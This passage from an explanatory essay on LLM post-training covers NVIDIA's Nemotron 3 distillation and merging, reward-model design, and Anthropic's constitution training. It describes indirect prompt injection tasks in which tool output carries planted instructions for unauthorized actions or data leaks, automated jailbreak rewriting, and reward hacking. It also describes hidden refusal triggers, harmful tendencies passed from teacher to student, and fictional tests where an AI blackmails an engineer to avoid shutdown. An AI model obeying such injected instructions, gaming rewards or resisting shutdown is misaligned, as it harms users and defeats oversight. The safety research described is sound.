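0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.22

A version that needs less compute scores only the word the student wrote. That word gets an advantage of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) ≈ +0.47 if it is the teacher's more likely word, and ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −0.92 if it is the other. These average −0.22, so both versions push the student in the same direction, but the single-word version is noisier.

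Unlike GRPO, this method gives each token its own advantage. However, no verifier checks the result, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes too.

Developers disagree about which version works better. DeepSeek-AI compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because it found that the version that needs less computation often made training unstable. In NVIDIA's preliminary experiments, the fuller comparison brought no improvement and led to lower scores on some agent tests. NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's full probabilities are unreliable on text the teacher would rarely write itself.

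### Why NVIDIA added specialists

For the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA kept a mixed stage like those of the smaller Nemotron 3 models. But as the number of environments grew, each domain supplied a smaller share of the prompts in a batch. According to NVIDIA, this diluted each domain's learning signal and made the domains harder to balance.

If NVIDIA counts batches here as it does for one of its specialists, each step of the mixed stage used 8,192 rollouts, with 16 per prompt, or 512 prompts. NVIDIA lists about 15 areas of training. An even split would give each area about 34 prompts per step, while a specialist's run can devote every prompt to its own area. NVIDIA has not published the actual split.

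NVIDIA describes 11 teachers:

| Teacher | What it trained on |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Agent SFT data, single steps from agent tasks, then complete fixes in code repositories |
| Office work | Professional assignments with reference files, ending in a spreadsheet, report or other product |
| Search | Recorded searches that show how to discard or summarize old results when the context fills up |
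| Terminal use | Expert recordings of tasks that can take up to an hour |
| Conversational tool use | Conversations with tools, including tasks where each step depends on the last |
| Usability | Structured formats, document extraction, citations and text styling |
| Agentic safety | Ordinary requests where a tool returns text with hidden malicious instructions |
| Chat | Several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback |
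| Instruction following and factuality | Complex instructions, declining to answer when uncertain, and some human-feedback data |
| STEM and general reasoning | Science, math, code and general SFT data, then reinforcement learning on the humanities and sociology |
| Competitive coding | 3,500 contest problems, starting from the STEM teacher |

NVIDIA trained the search teacher only with SFT and several others on single steps of recorded tasks, so the list mixes imitation with reinforcement learning. The only prompt count NVIDIA gives for a teacher's reinforcement learning is the 3,500 contest problems left after it removed every problem the STEM teacher solved in all eight attempts.

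### A STEM teacher that finished on the humanities

NVIDIA set the STEM teacher's SFT mix by tokens instead of examples because response lengths varied widely between sources. Of the 40 billion tokens, science reasoning made up 59%, math 24%, competitive coding 10% and general requests 7.5%. The science part also included questions from outside the sciences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, generated most of the solutions.

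After SFT, the model was already strong in math, code and natural science, so NVIDIA focused reinforcement learning on fields such as the humanities and sociology, with 128 prompts per step. NVIDIA reports significant improvements in all domains, including those this last stage did not target.

| Test | Student | STEM teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 25.6 | 32.1 |
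| GPQA, graduate-level science | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 85.7 | 87.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| IMOAnswerBench, olympiad math | 84.5 | 92.5 |
| Apex Shortlist, competition math | 68.9 | 85.4 |

The table combines the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much of the math gain came from the humanities questions. Scores taken between the two stages would show this. If the claim is right, a list of the final prompts can be a poor guide to which skills improved.

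### Two merges

The student in the first merge was the model from the mixed stage. NVIDIA then trained more teachers from the merged model and merged again, reusing the earlier teachers. Each batch had 1,024 prompts with one rollout each, because extra rollouts didn't help. For most agent tasks, the student wrote only one turn, much as in PivotRL.

The last column of the table below shows how much of the gap the two merges closed between the mixed-stage model and the specialist.

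| Test | SFT | Mixed stage | First merge | Second merge | Specialist | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, terminal tasks | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPval, office work | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| TauBench Telecom, customer service | 55.7 | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
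| BrowseComp, web search | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| IMOAnswerBench, olympiad math | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |
| OmniScience, avoiding false answers | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| IFBench, instruction following | 62.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
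| Multi-Challenge, long conversations | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |

The final model beat the terminal specialist by 4 points. NVIDIA suggests that some skill came from the office teacher, since the advantage was clearest on data science tasks. The table has no test of safety or open-ended chat quality, so it doesn't show how much the student learned from the safety and chat teachers.

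These gains also depended on a "warmup" before distillation, a short round of SFT on data like the teachers' own. NVIDIA added it because many teachers had gone through different SFT from the student, which made their scores on the student's text less reliable. On office work, the student rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with the warmup and to 35.3 without it. On web search, it rose from 31.0 to 44.4 with the warmup and to 33.0 without it.

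The warmup hardly helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where the merges closed only 17% of the gap. NVIDIA attributes this to the STEM teacher having learned new ways of reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions. In on-policy distillation, the teacher can only score what the student writes, and the student rarely reasoned in these ways. GRPO is also limited to learning from what the model itself writes.

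### What a share of the mix now means

A domain can have a different share at each point in such a recipe.

| Quantity | What it affects | DeepSeek-V4 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to train the teacher | What the teacher learned | Not published | Partly published: 3,500 problems for competitive coding's reinforcement learning, and counts of math and coding problems for the STEM teacher's SFT |
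| Student's prompts assigned to the teacher | How often the student practices that domain in the merge | Not published | 1,024 per batch in total, with no split |
| Teacher's weight | How strongly each of those prompts counts | Not published | Not published |

NVIDIA's formula defines its symbol for a domain's weight as the "sampling or loss weight", so the symbol can stand for either of the last two rows.

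In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a math teacher on 95,000 prompts and a chat teacher on 5,000. In the merge, the student answers 20,000 prompts for each teacher, and the developer gives the chat teacher three times the math teacher's weight. Math responses average 10,000 tokens and chat responses 500.

| Invented example | Math | Chat | Chat's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to train the teacher | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
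| Student's prompts in the merge | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Teacher's weight | 1 | 3 | n/a |
| Weighted responses | 20,000 | 60,000 | 75% |
| Weighted tokens | 200 million | 30 million | 13% |

Chat makes up 75% of the merge if the developer averages the loss within each response, but only 13% if the developer averages over all tokens, despite chat's large weight. In the first case, any habit the chat teacher picked up from its 5,000 prompts, including ways of scoring well on a flawed reward model, would strongly influence the final model.

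In practice, the weights can be far more uneven. Gao and colleagues needed weights of 0.69 for math, 0.66 for code and 32.7 for instruction following to give each an equal share of the loss in their small model.

Their experiments also compare merging with mixed reinforcement learning. The three specialists averaged 32.4 across their own domains, a single mixed run reached 29.0, and a simple merge reached 28.1. The merge beat the mixed run, scoring 31.2, only after the researchers balanced the domains, shifted weight toward those where the student was furthest from its teacher, and kept the student's probabilities up to date between updates. Training the domains separately therefore moves the balancing problem that NVIDIA wanted to solve into the merge.

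Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, found the same with specialists that had moved further from the student. They merged six specialists into a 35-billion-parameter model at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company. A simple merge recovered 30% of the specialists' average gain, and their full method recovered 97%. Agent tasks had the largest share of tokens in the simple merge, yet the model's score on them fell from 72.9 to 69.3. In the main stage of the full method, averaging over all tokens instead of weighting each teacher equally lowered the recovered gain by 30.6 percentage points. Replacing prompts that only the specialist could solve with random ones lowered it by 13.9 points.

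*Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights during the run. It reduces a teacher's influence as the student's test results catch up and raises it again if the student falls back. In a recipe like this, even a published starting weight would not show how much a domain contributed to the whole merge.

### What passes from teacher to student

Two experiments suggest that a math specialist which has become worse at giving advice can harm the student model, even if the student learns from it only on math.

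In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept harm to people when it served a business goal, and another to avoid it. These copies were the teachers. Two smaller student models then answered 6,943 ordinary knowledge questions, and the teachers only scored their answers. Tang and Yen later gave the students a test in which an agent must choose between its goal and people's safety.

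| Teacher that scored the answers | Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm | Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Original model | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 35.8% | 42.5% |

The harm-accepting teacher clearly affected both students, although none of the questions concerned safety. The harm-avoiding teacher left the Qwen student almost unchanged from the original model. In related experiments where students imitated the teachers' text, refusals of harmful requests did not change consistently, so a teacher can pass on one tendency without changing safety behavior overall.

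Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give harmful responses on a narrow set of topics. On-policy distillation on harmless prompts passed some of this behavior to students that started from the same original model, and it passed on more than SFT on the teacher's answers did. The prompts affected how much of the behavior students picked up, and the teacher determined which kinds of requests it appeared in most. An aligned teacher could also restore alignment in a misaligned student.

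Developers can also deliberately transfer safety from one model to another. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a small model became more resistant to attacks when a safety-trained teacher scored text the small model wrote than when the small model learned from text the teacher wrote, and it stayed about as useful.

Whether a student model inherits rare behavior may depend more on the distillation method. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's text inherited little of its hidden tendency to refuse requests containing a trigger, while students trained on the teacher's token probabilities could inherit much more.

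All of these experiments used teachers chosen or built to have a strong tendency. A specialist trained on ordinary math may have drifted much less, and so would have less to pass on. But testing only its math before the merge would miss any such drift, and so would checking only the merge prompts for harmful content.

### What the student loses

*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested merged models on tasks the merge had not covered. The student models, based on Qwen3-8B, reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the kinds of math in the training data. On harder competitions, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from.

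Merging still lowered scores less than mixed reinforcement learning did. When the researchers combined several math datasets, merged models lost an average of 11.2 points on the harder competitions and mixed runs lost 15.7. The researchers did not tune the balance between datasets for either method, so tuning it could change the gap.

Skills learned from separate teachers also did not always combine. One student improved at both coding and reading long documents, but its score on coding questions about long documents was 44 both before and after training, while its two teachers scored 50 and 58. This matters because everyday requests often need skills from more than one specialist. For example, helping a user write a difficult message to a colleague takes both instruction following and good judgment about people.

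Even with a stronger teacher, students trained only on grade-school math got worse at harder problems. After the researchers replaced a tenth of the prompts with more varied math, the student beat its starting model on all five math tests.

Developers can also protect earlier behavior by using an earlier version of the student as one of the teachers. When Wang and colleagues added coding prompts scored by the starting model, a math student model gained 6.7 points on AIME 2025 and lost only 0.2 on grade-school math. Liang and colleagues assigned about a sixth of their new prompts to a "self-teacher", a frozen copy of the student from the start of the merge. Without it, the student recovered 61% of the specialists' gain instead of 91%, and it kept drifting from its starting point.

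For Ultra, NVIDIA used the model from the mixed stage as a self-teacher in areas that no specialist covered. The self-teacher works much like a KL penalty, but only on the prompts it receives. These areas could include personal advice or moral questions, but NVIDIA does not list them or say how many prompts covered them.

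## How much chat, safety and moral content there is

Many recipes use only broad labels, such as "general", "chat" and "alignment", for training data other than math, code and tools. These labels can cover at least five kinds of content: helpfulness in conversation, creative writing and role-play, refusal of harmful requests, honesty about what the model doesn't know, and moral questions or dilemmas.

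| Content | Recipes that include it in reinforcement learning | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness in conversation | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, Olmo 3, GLM-5, Motif 3, Nemotron 3 | Usually a reward model, a judge model or the model itself |
| Creative writing and role-play | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, Olmo 3 | The same as for conversation |
| Refusal of harmful requests | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, Nemotron 3 | A safety reward model, a judge model or a dedicated environment |
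| Honesty and abstention | Kimi K2, Motif 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra | A judge that checks factual claims, or partial credit for declining to answer |
| Moral questions or dilemmas | None lists it | n/a |

Tülu 3 and Mellum 2 list none of the five. Few of the others give counts. Harmlessness prompts make up 7% or 8% of DeepSeek-R1's listed prompts, and WildChat requests, the closest to everyday conversation, make up 7% of Olmo 3 Think's.

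A model can do well on one kind of chat and less well on another. In NVIDIA's tests on version 2 of ArenaHard, Nemotron 3 Nano beat a Qwen3 model of similar size by 22.5 points on hard prompts but trailed it by 2.8 on creative writing. The average of the two scores, 67.7 against 57.8, does not show this difference. Creative writing is also what developers most often leave to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as Moonshot AI did for Kimi k1.5 and the Qwen team did for Qwen3.

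### How Nemotron scores conversation

For the Nemotron 3 models, NVIDIA uses a generative reward model. Given the conversation, the latest request and two candidate responses, it first writes an assessment of each response's strengths and weaknesses. It then scores each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

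NVIDIA trained this reward model with GRPO too. In the version for Nemotron 3 Nano, its own reward was

−10 × F − |error in first score| − |error in second score| − |error in ranking|

where F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the correct labels are 5, 2 and 1 and the model predicts 4, 2 and 2, it gets −2. Some of the labels came from people who had compared responses, and others from synthetic safety examples. Agreement with human raters thus becomes a task that a rule can score, though nothing in the formula checks whether the raters were right.

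NVIDIA arranges the 16 responses to a prompt in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbors. This takes 16 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120, which is too slow. Each response is shown first in one comparison and second in the other, because judge models can favor a position. Its reward is the average of its two scores.

If the two scores in a pair are equal, the ranking breaks the tie. The first score rises by 3.5 minus the ranking, and the second falls by the same amount. If both responses get a 4 and the ranking is 2, the scores become 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3 points. Scores of 4 and 3 would have left a gap of only 1.

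Nano's reasoning grew longer during this training even though the reward model scored only the final answers. NVIDIA added a reward for being shorter than the other responses in the group, worth up to half a point for the reasoning and half a point for the answer. Good responses that were also the shortest could earn a further bonus. Length fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. But a full point is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5, and a person describing a family quarrel may not want the shortest good answer. The chat reward here also trains a preference for brevity, which the label "chat" doesn't reveal.

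NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Super's reward model to follow written principles. A developer can add a principle to the reward model's input, and the model then judges the two responses by it. NVIDIA used principles to guide Super's behavior on topics such as its identity and safety. Given several principles, Ultra's reward model produces two scores and a ranking for each one, then an overall judgment, and only the overall scores become the reward. The reward model therefore handles trade-offs between principles, such as candor and tact, internally, without a published weighting.

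The principles also let NVIDIA change what it rewards without retraining the reward model. Ultra's chat teacher went through several rounds of reinforcement learning. After each round, NVIDIA tested it on internal chat benchmarks and chose new data to address its weaknesses. The task mix therefore changed between rounds, and a single list of prompts would describe only one of them.

### Refusing too little and too much

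Super uses two safety environments with opposing aims, because rewarding refusals alone pushes a model towards refusing everything, which would make it safe but useless. One environment trains the model to resist jailbreaks, and the other trains it to stop refusing safety-related requests that it should answer.

The jailbreak prompts began as requests from the SFT data. NVIDIA used an automated process that repeatedly rewrote them to get past an early SFT checkpoint, and kept the versions that often succeeded. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2's jailbreak prompts in a similar way. Prompts that defeat an early checkpoint may stop working as the model improves, and if every rollout in a group resists the attack, the group produces no learning signal. The number of jailbreak prompts could therefore overstate how much the model learned from them late in the run.

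Nano has no safety environment in its mixed stage, but it still received some safety training through its reward model. NVIDIA trained the reward model on pairs of responses that favored safe responses over unsafe ones for harmful requests, and answers over needless refusals for harmless requests. Nano then trained on the same prompts as the reward model.

### Instructions hidden in a tool's output

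Ultra's agentic safety teacher addresses indirect prompt injection, an attack that arises only when a model uses tools. For example, an assistant might open a support ticket to summarize it and find an instruction to change a customer's record, which the user never asked for.

In each of NVIDIA's training tasks, the user makes an ordinary request that requires a tool for reading something, such as a résumé or a product description. The text the tool returns includes a planted instruction to use a more sensitive tool that the request doesn't require, so the list of tool calls shows whether the model obeyed. The planted instructions ask for unauthorized actions, changes to data, disruption of a service or leaks of information. NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite them until Nemotron 3 Nano obeyed, and kept only those that worked.

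A rollout passes unless the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen arguments, so the check needs no judge model. This makes agentic safety one of the few parts of safety that a program can score reliably.

The test is also narrow. An agent that called the sensitive tool with slightly different arguments would pass. An agent that did nothing would pass too, so the training also has to reward finishing the user's task. An agent gets no credit for telling the user about the planted instruction, which a conscientious human assistant would surely do.

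### Rewarding "I don't know"

A verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing, because a guess might earn the point and declining to answer earns nothing. One remedy is to give partial credit for declining. If wrong answers still earn 0, a model then scores higher on average by answering only when its chance of being right is greater than that credit. Motif 3's long-document questions give a third of a point for declining, so if a wrong answer there also earns nothing, answering is still the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above one third.

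In GRPO, the effect of declining also depends on the rest of the group. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts decline and earn a third of a point each. If the other 12 are wrong, the group's mean reward is 0.08, so declining scores above average and training makes it more likely. If the other 12 are right, the mean is 0.83, and training makes declining less likely. The model thus learns to decline on the kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

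Too much credit for declining to answer would teach the model to decline hard questions it could have answered. NVIDIA adjusted this credit throughout the training of Ultra's factuality teacher to balance accuracy against false answers. It also mixed in chat prompts scored by the generative reward model to keep the teacher from overfitting to its environments.

Abstention is only one part of honesty. A model's feedback on someone's business plan may be free of factual errors and still far too kind. Kimi K2's check for unsupported claims wouldn't catch this flattery. A reward model trained on people's preferences could encourage it, since people often like to hear that they are right.

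### Looking for moral questions

None of the open recipes described so far lists moral reasoning as a reinforcement learning category. The closest thing to an explicit moral dataset is in Ultra's pretraining data. NVIDIA made multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios from two research datasets, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry, and had a Qwen model write out reasoning for some of them. A verifier could grade these questions, since each has a correct option, but NVIDIA describes them as pretraining data, not as a reinforcement learning environment.

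The absence of a category is weak evidence that a model never practiced on moral questions. Several parts of these mixes could contain them:

- DeepSeek-R1's general prompts and the WildChat requests in Olmo 3 come from broad collections, and people do ask chat models what they ought to do.
- Ultra's STEM teacher finished with reinforcement learning on the humanities and sociology, which could include exam questions about ethics.
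- Nemotron's written principles and Kimi K2's rubrics can reward moral qualities in a response to a request that isn't about morality.

Philosophy exam questions, requests for moral advice and safety prompts would train different things. An exam question about Kant tests whether the model knows what Kant wrote, while a request for advice on whether to report a friend tests how it weighs loyalty against harm. The reward for a safety prompt usually depends on whether the model refused or complied, but a real dilemma has reasons on both sides.

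The number of moral dilemmas could also be very small. If 1% of the WildChat prompts on the Olmo 3 Think list were moral dilemmas, the list would contain about 71 of them among its 104,869 prompts. Anyone can inspect the prompts for Olmo 3 and for the part of the Nemotron data that NVIDIA has released. Dataset cards, the pages that describe a released dataset, may use finer labels than the reports do, but a proper count would require classifying the prompts themselves. A search for the word "ethical" would miss a user who asks whether to tell a sister about her husband's affair. Outsiders can't make this count for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models because the full prompt lists aren't public.

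Researchers have tried rewarding moral reasoning on a small scale. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes training models with PPO on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The reward is

R = R_game + β × R_reasoning

where R_game is the payoff from the game and β sets the weight of the second term. For that term, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the player's reasoning from 0 to 4. It considers the quality of the reasoning, whether the reasoning supports the chosen move, whether it is consistent with a duty-based ethics, and whether the model is merely gaming the score.

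The experiment shows that a developer can score moral reasoning, but the score depends on the choice of ethical theory, and a math verifier involves no comparable choice. This experiment used duty-based ethics rather than, for example, judging an act by its consequences. The researchers did not validate the judge against human moral judgments.

### Why most of this content is in SFT and DPO

In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, most of the chat and safety content comes before reinforcement learning. This is partly true of Nemotron too, despite its safety environments. Ultra's SFT data includes about 135,000 safety examples, a third in English and the rest translated into six languages. NVIDIA translated the translations back into English and dropped those whose meaning had changed too much, about 10% to 15% per language. The English examples come from Super, whose SFT set has more than 7 million examples.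 If Super used each of its 45,000 safety examples once, they made up about 0.6% of the set, compared with 12% of Tülu 3's.

SFT can also teach finer distinctions than a reward for refusing. NVIDIA first assigns each of Super's safety prompts a type of response. Someone at risk of self-harm should get supportive resources, such as a helpline. Other requests call for a refusal with a short explanation, or for an answer to the harmless part of the request. A model then writes reasoning about why the prompt is sensitive and a response based on it. NVIDIA adapted this from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model reasons about a written safety policy before it answers.

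The boundary between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning is not sharp, because a reward model shaped Ultra's conversation before reinforcement learning began. For Ultra's chat SFT data, NVIDIA took opening prompts from WildChat and a similar collection, had another developer's model, GLM-5, write several responses to each, and used a generative reward model to pick the best. A language model then played the user in the following turns, asking for clarification or challenging the answer, so only some of the prompts came from people.

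Developers limit or exclude open-ended content in reinforcement learning mainly because no verifier can check it and because of reward hacking. NVIDIA reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one. Reward models that reason before scoring had reduced the hacking, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built Ultra's reward model from Ultra itself.

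### Rubrics and a model that grades itself

Both reasons are weaker than they were in early 2025, because developers can now use rubrics to break a judgment into smaller parts. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training a model to write research reports. Each rubric item has a weight, and a judge model scores the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item.

The same method could apply to a moral question. Suppose a user has found out that a colleague is padding expense claims and asks what to do. In an invented rubric, the score is the weighted average of four items:

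| Item | Weight | Judge's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers everyone the decision affects | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Points out what the user doesn't yet know | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Offers practical options | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Avoids lecturing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | | 6 |

The response earns 6/8, or 0.75. The rubric doesn't require a verdict on whether to report the colleague, so two responses that reach opposite conclusions could both score well. This partly answers the objection that moral questions have no correct answer. But whoever writes the rubric still chooses the items and weights, and a model could learn to mention everyone affected in a single perfunctory sentence.

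In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI dropped the kind of reward model it had used for DeepSeek-R1. For tasks that are hard to verify, it wrote prompts with rubrics and had the model in training act as a generative reward model, grading its own rollouts. Reinforcement learning improves the model's responses and its grading together. DeepSeek-AI says the model's reasoning ability carries over into its grading, so a small and varied set of human annotations is enough.

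DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to give feedback on the model's own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per judgment. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that taking the majority of six votes raised the model's score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6. The score rose 4.9 points on reasoning and 2.5 on safety, but did not improve on easy chat comparisons. Voting reduces random errors, but if a model consistently prefers confident answers, all six votes will share that preference.

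*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents a case in which a DeepSeek reward model that returned only a number was biased, while one that wrote out principles and critiques judged better. In another case, the second model failed because it could not assess facts that depended on current data, and the paper notes that it may also weigh its principles badly. These few chosen cases illustrate a difference between the methods but don't show how large it is.

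If a model overlooks something when it writes, it may overlook the same thing when it grades its own work. DeepSeek-AI calls the scores highly robust, but a better test would be whether people who haven't seen the scores agree with them late in training, when the model has had time to find flaws in its own grading. Writing good rubrics is also slow. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses rubrics to choose training examples for software agents, reports that designing them is still largely manual. It also found that the judge didn't need to be an expert to be useful, but it is much less clear whether this holds outside software, for example for advice about a marriage.

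Rubrics and stronger judges have weakened the case for leaving open-ended content out of reinforcement learning, and newer recipes include more of it. If a developer still includes no moral questions, that probably reflects a choice about priorities, or about whose values to reward, as much as a technical limit.

### Training on a constitution

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how they want their models to behave, and Anthropic has explained in some detail how it trains on its document. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, because they expect narrow training to have wide effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn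 that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data. These include material that teaches it, conversations to which it is relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Reward models learn from rankings, so the constitution can affect reinforcement learning without appearing as a domain in the task mix. In his lecture slides, Lambert similarly describes Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, as an input to training rather than a statement of how the finished model behaves. That constitution drew on sources including the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

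In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe some of this training at Anthropic. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests, such as one where an AI agent can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often each version misbehaved in three such tests.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
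|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset consists of moral questions in the sense used here. A user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. The dataset matched the result of one 28 times its size, even though the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI and the conversations involve no tools. The effect also depended on Claude rewriting each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step the rate was 19%, although a count of moral prompts would be the same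 for both versions.

These results come from SFT. Kutasov and colleagues say they have also used the same sets of prompts in reinforcement learning, with similar effects, so at least one leading developer has trained on ethical dilemmas this way. They don't say how many prompts they used. They also added tool descriptions to Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness, nearly all of which had been plain conversations when the company trained Claude 4. The model never needed the tools, but adding the descriptions made its behavior in the tests improve somewhat faster.

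The researchers also trained models on documents instead of conversations, using synthetic texts about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmlessness. Those environments reward much the same behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit would last through a long run on math and code.

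Kutasov and colleagues think Claude originally misbehaved because its safety training didn't cover situations with tools, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. In support, they found that Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI another name. If they are right, reinforcement learning left in place some unwanted behavior that Claude had learned from human text.

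### Training toward a specification

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its subjects include conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, honesty, personality and style. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a target that the company can train toward and test against, and says that models don't yet follow it perfectly. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models don't yet follow its constitution perfectly.

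Anthropic describes how its constitution becomes training data, while OpenAI's documents give more attention to checking and revising its specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the specification. For an earlier version, OpenAI collected difficult prompts, especially from real use, and ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. It acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views. OpenAI could also train on prompts that test compliance, using a judge model to score each response against the relevant passage, but the published tests don't show that it does.

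OpenAI has used reinforcement learning on conversations to strengthen qualities such as truthfulness and humility, according to company statements reproduced on the website Sulat. The conversations were meant to be realistic, and in one experiment they were all about health. Nothing in the open recipes comes as close to training good character directly. OpenAI says only that the amount of data was small.

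## What training on narrow tasks does to other behavior

The published mixes contain mostly math, code and tool use, with little chat or safety data and no category for moral questions. Some people conclude that this training should leave a model's values mostly unchanged because it never addresses them. Others conclude that training a model to earn rewards on these tasks also changes the rest of its behavior, and that the mixes contain little to counteract this. Several experiments now test parts of both claims.

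### The argument and the reply

One argument that a model keeps its values through reinforcement learning on narrow tasks is that pretraining uses far more computation. Pretraining text is also full of people giving advice, arguing and judging one another's conduct, and the model learns from it what good behavior is. Reinforcement learning then adds a small amount of training on problems where those values hardly matter, so nothing in it pushes the model to change them.

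Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a version of the first half of this argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They expect training to reuse these characters because that is simpler than learning goal-directed behavior from scratch. As evidence, they note that a pretrained model's internal features mostly carry over to the finished model. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the later model.

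Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way, so training on code can change how the assistant behaves everywhere. Their account therefore doesn't support the claim that narrow training leaves values alone. They expect that much larger post-training would make models less similar to their pretrained versions. They had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition and give no measurement.

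The LessWrong post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* accepts that weak reinforcement learning may only select among characters. It argues that strong reinforcement learning does more, because it reinforces whatever earns the reward, whether or not any person would behave that way. Its main evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful under enough training pressure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese fits that description. But a model could reason in an odd style and still give humane advice. The post also does not specify where the change from weak to strong would occur.

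A LessWrong comment on the Anthropic essay *The Persona Selection Model* ties the change to computing power. It refers to AI 2027, a fictional scenario about AI development in which training for agency begins to have a significant effect as it comes to use more computing power than pretraining.

Developers can reward at scale only what they can score, so most of the training rewards a narrow range of behavior. Training on a mix of tasks can repair damage to the skills it rewards, but most mixes contain few or no prompts that would reveal whether a model had become worse at, for example, advising someone about a quarrel.

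### What a compute ratio measures

DeepSeek-AI used more than 10% as much computation for post-training as for pretraining, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was about 5%, but it covered only reinforcement learning. The V3.2 figure covers all of post-training, including the training of separate specialist models that wrote data for the final model.

Such a ratio measures the size of the budget, not which behavior the training rewarded. Two developers could each use 10%, with one putting all of it into olympiad problems and the other putting half of it into personal advice. The ratio is also a poor measure of the size of the updates, because much of the computation goes into generating rollouts, including some from groups that produce no learning signal.

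A small amount of training doesn't always have a small effect, as Anthropic's brief training on ethical dilemmas showed. A developer could also do a lot of reinforcement learning and still preserve conversational behavior by rewarding it throughout.

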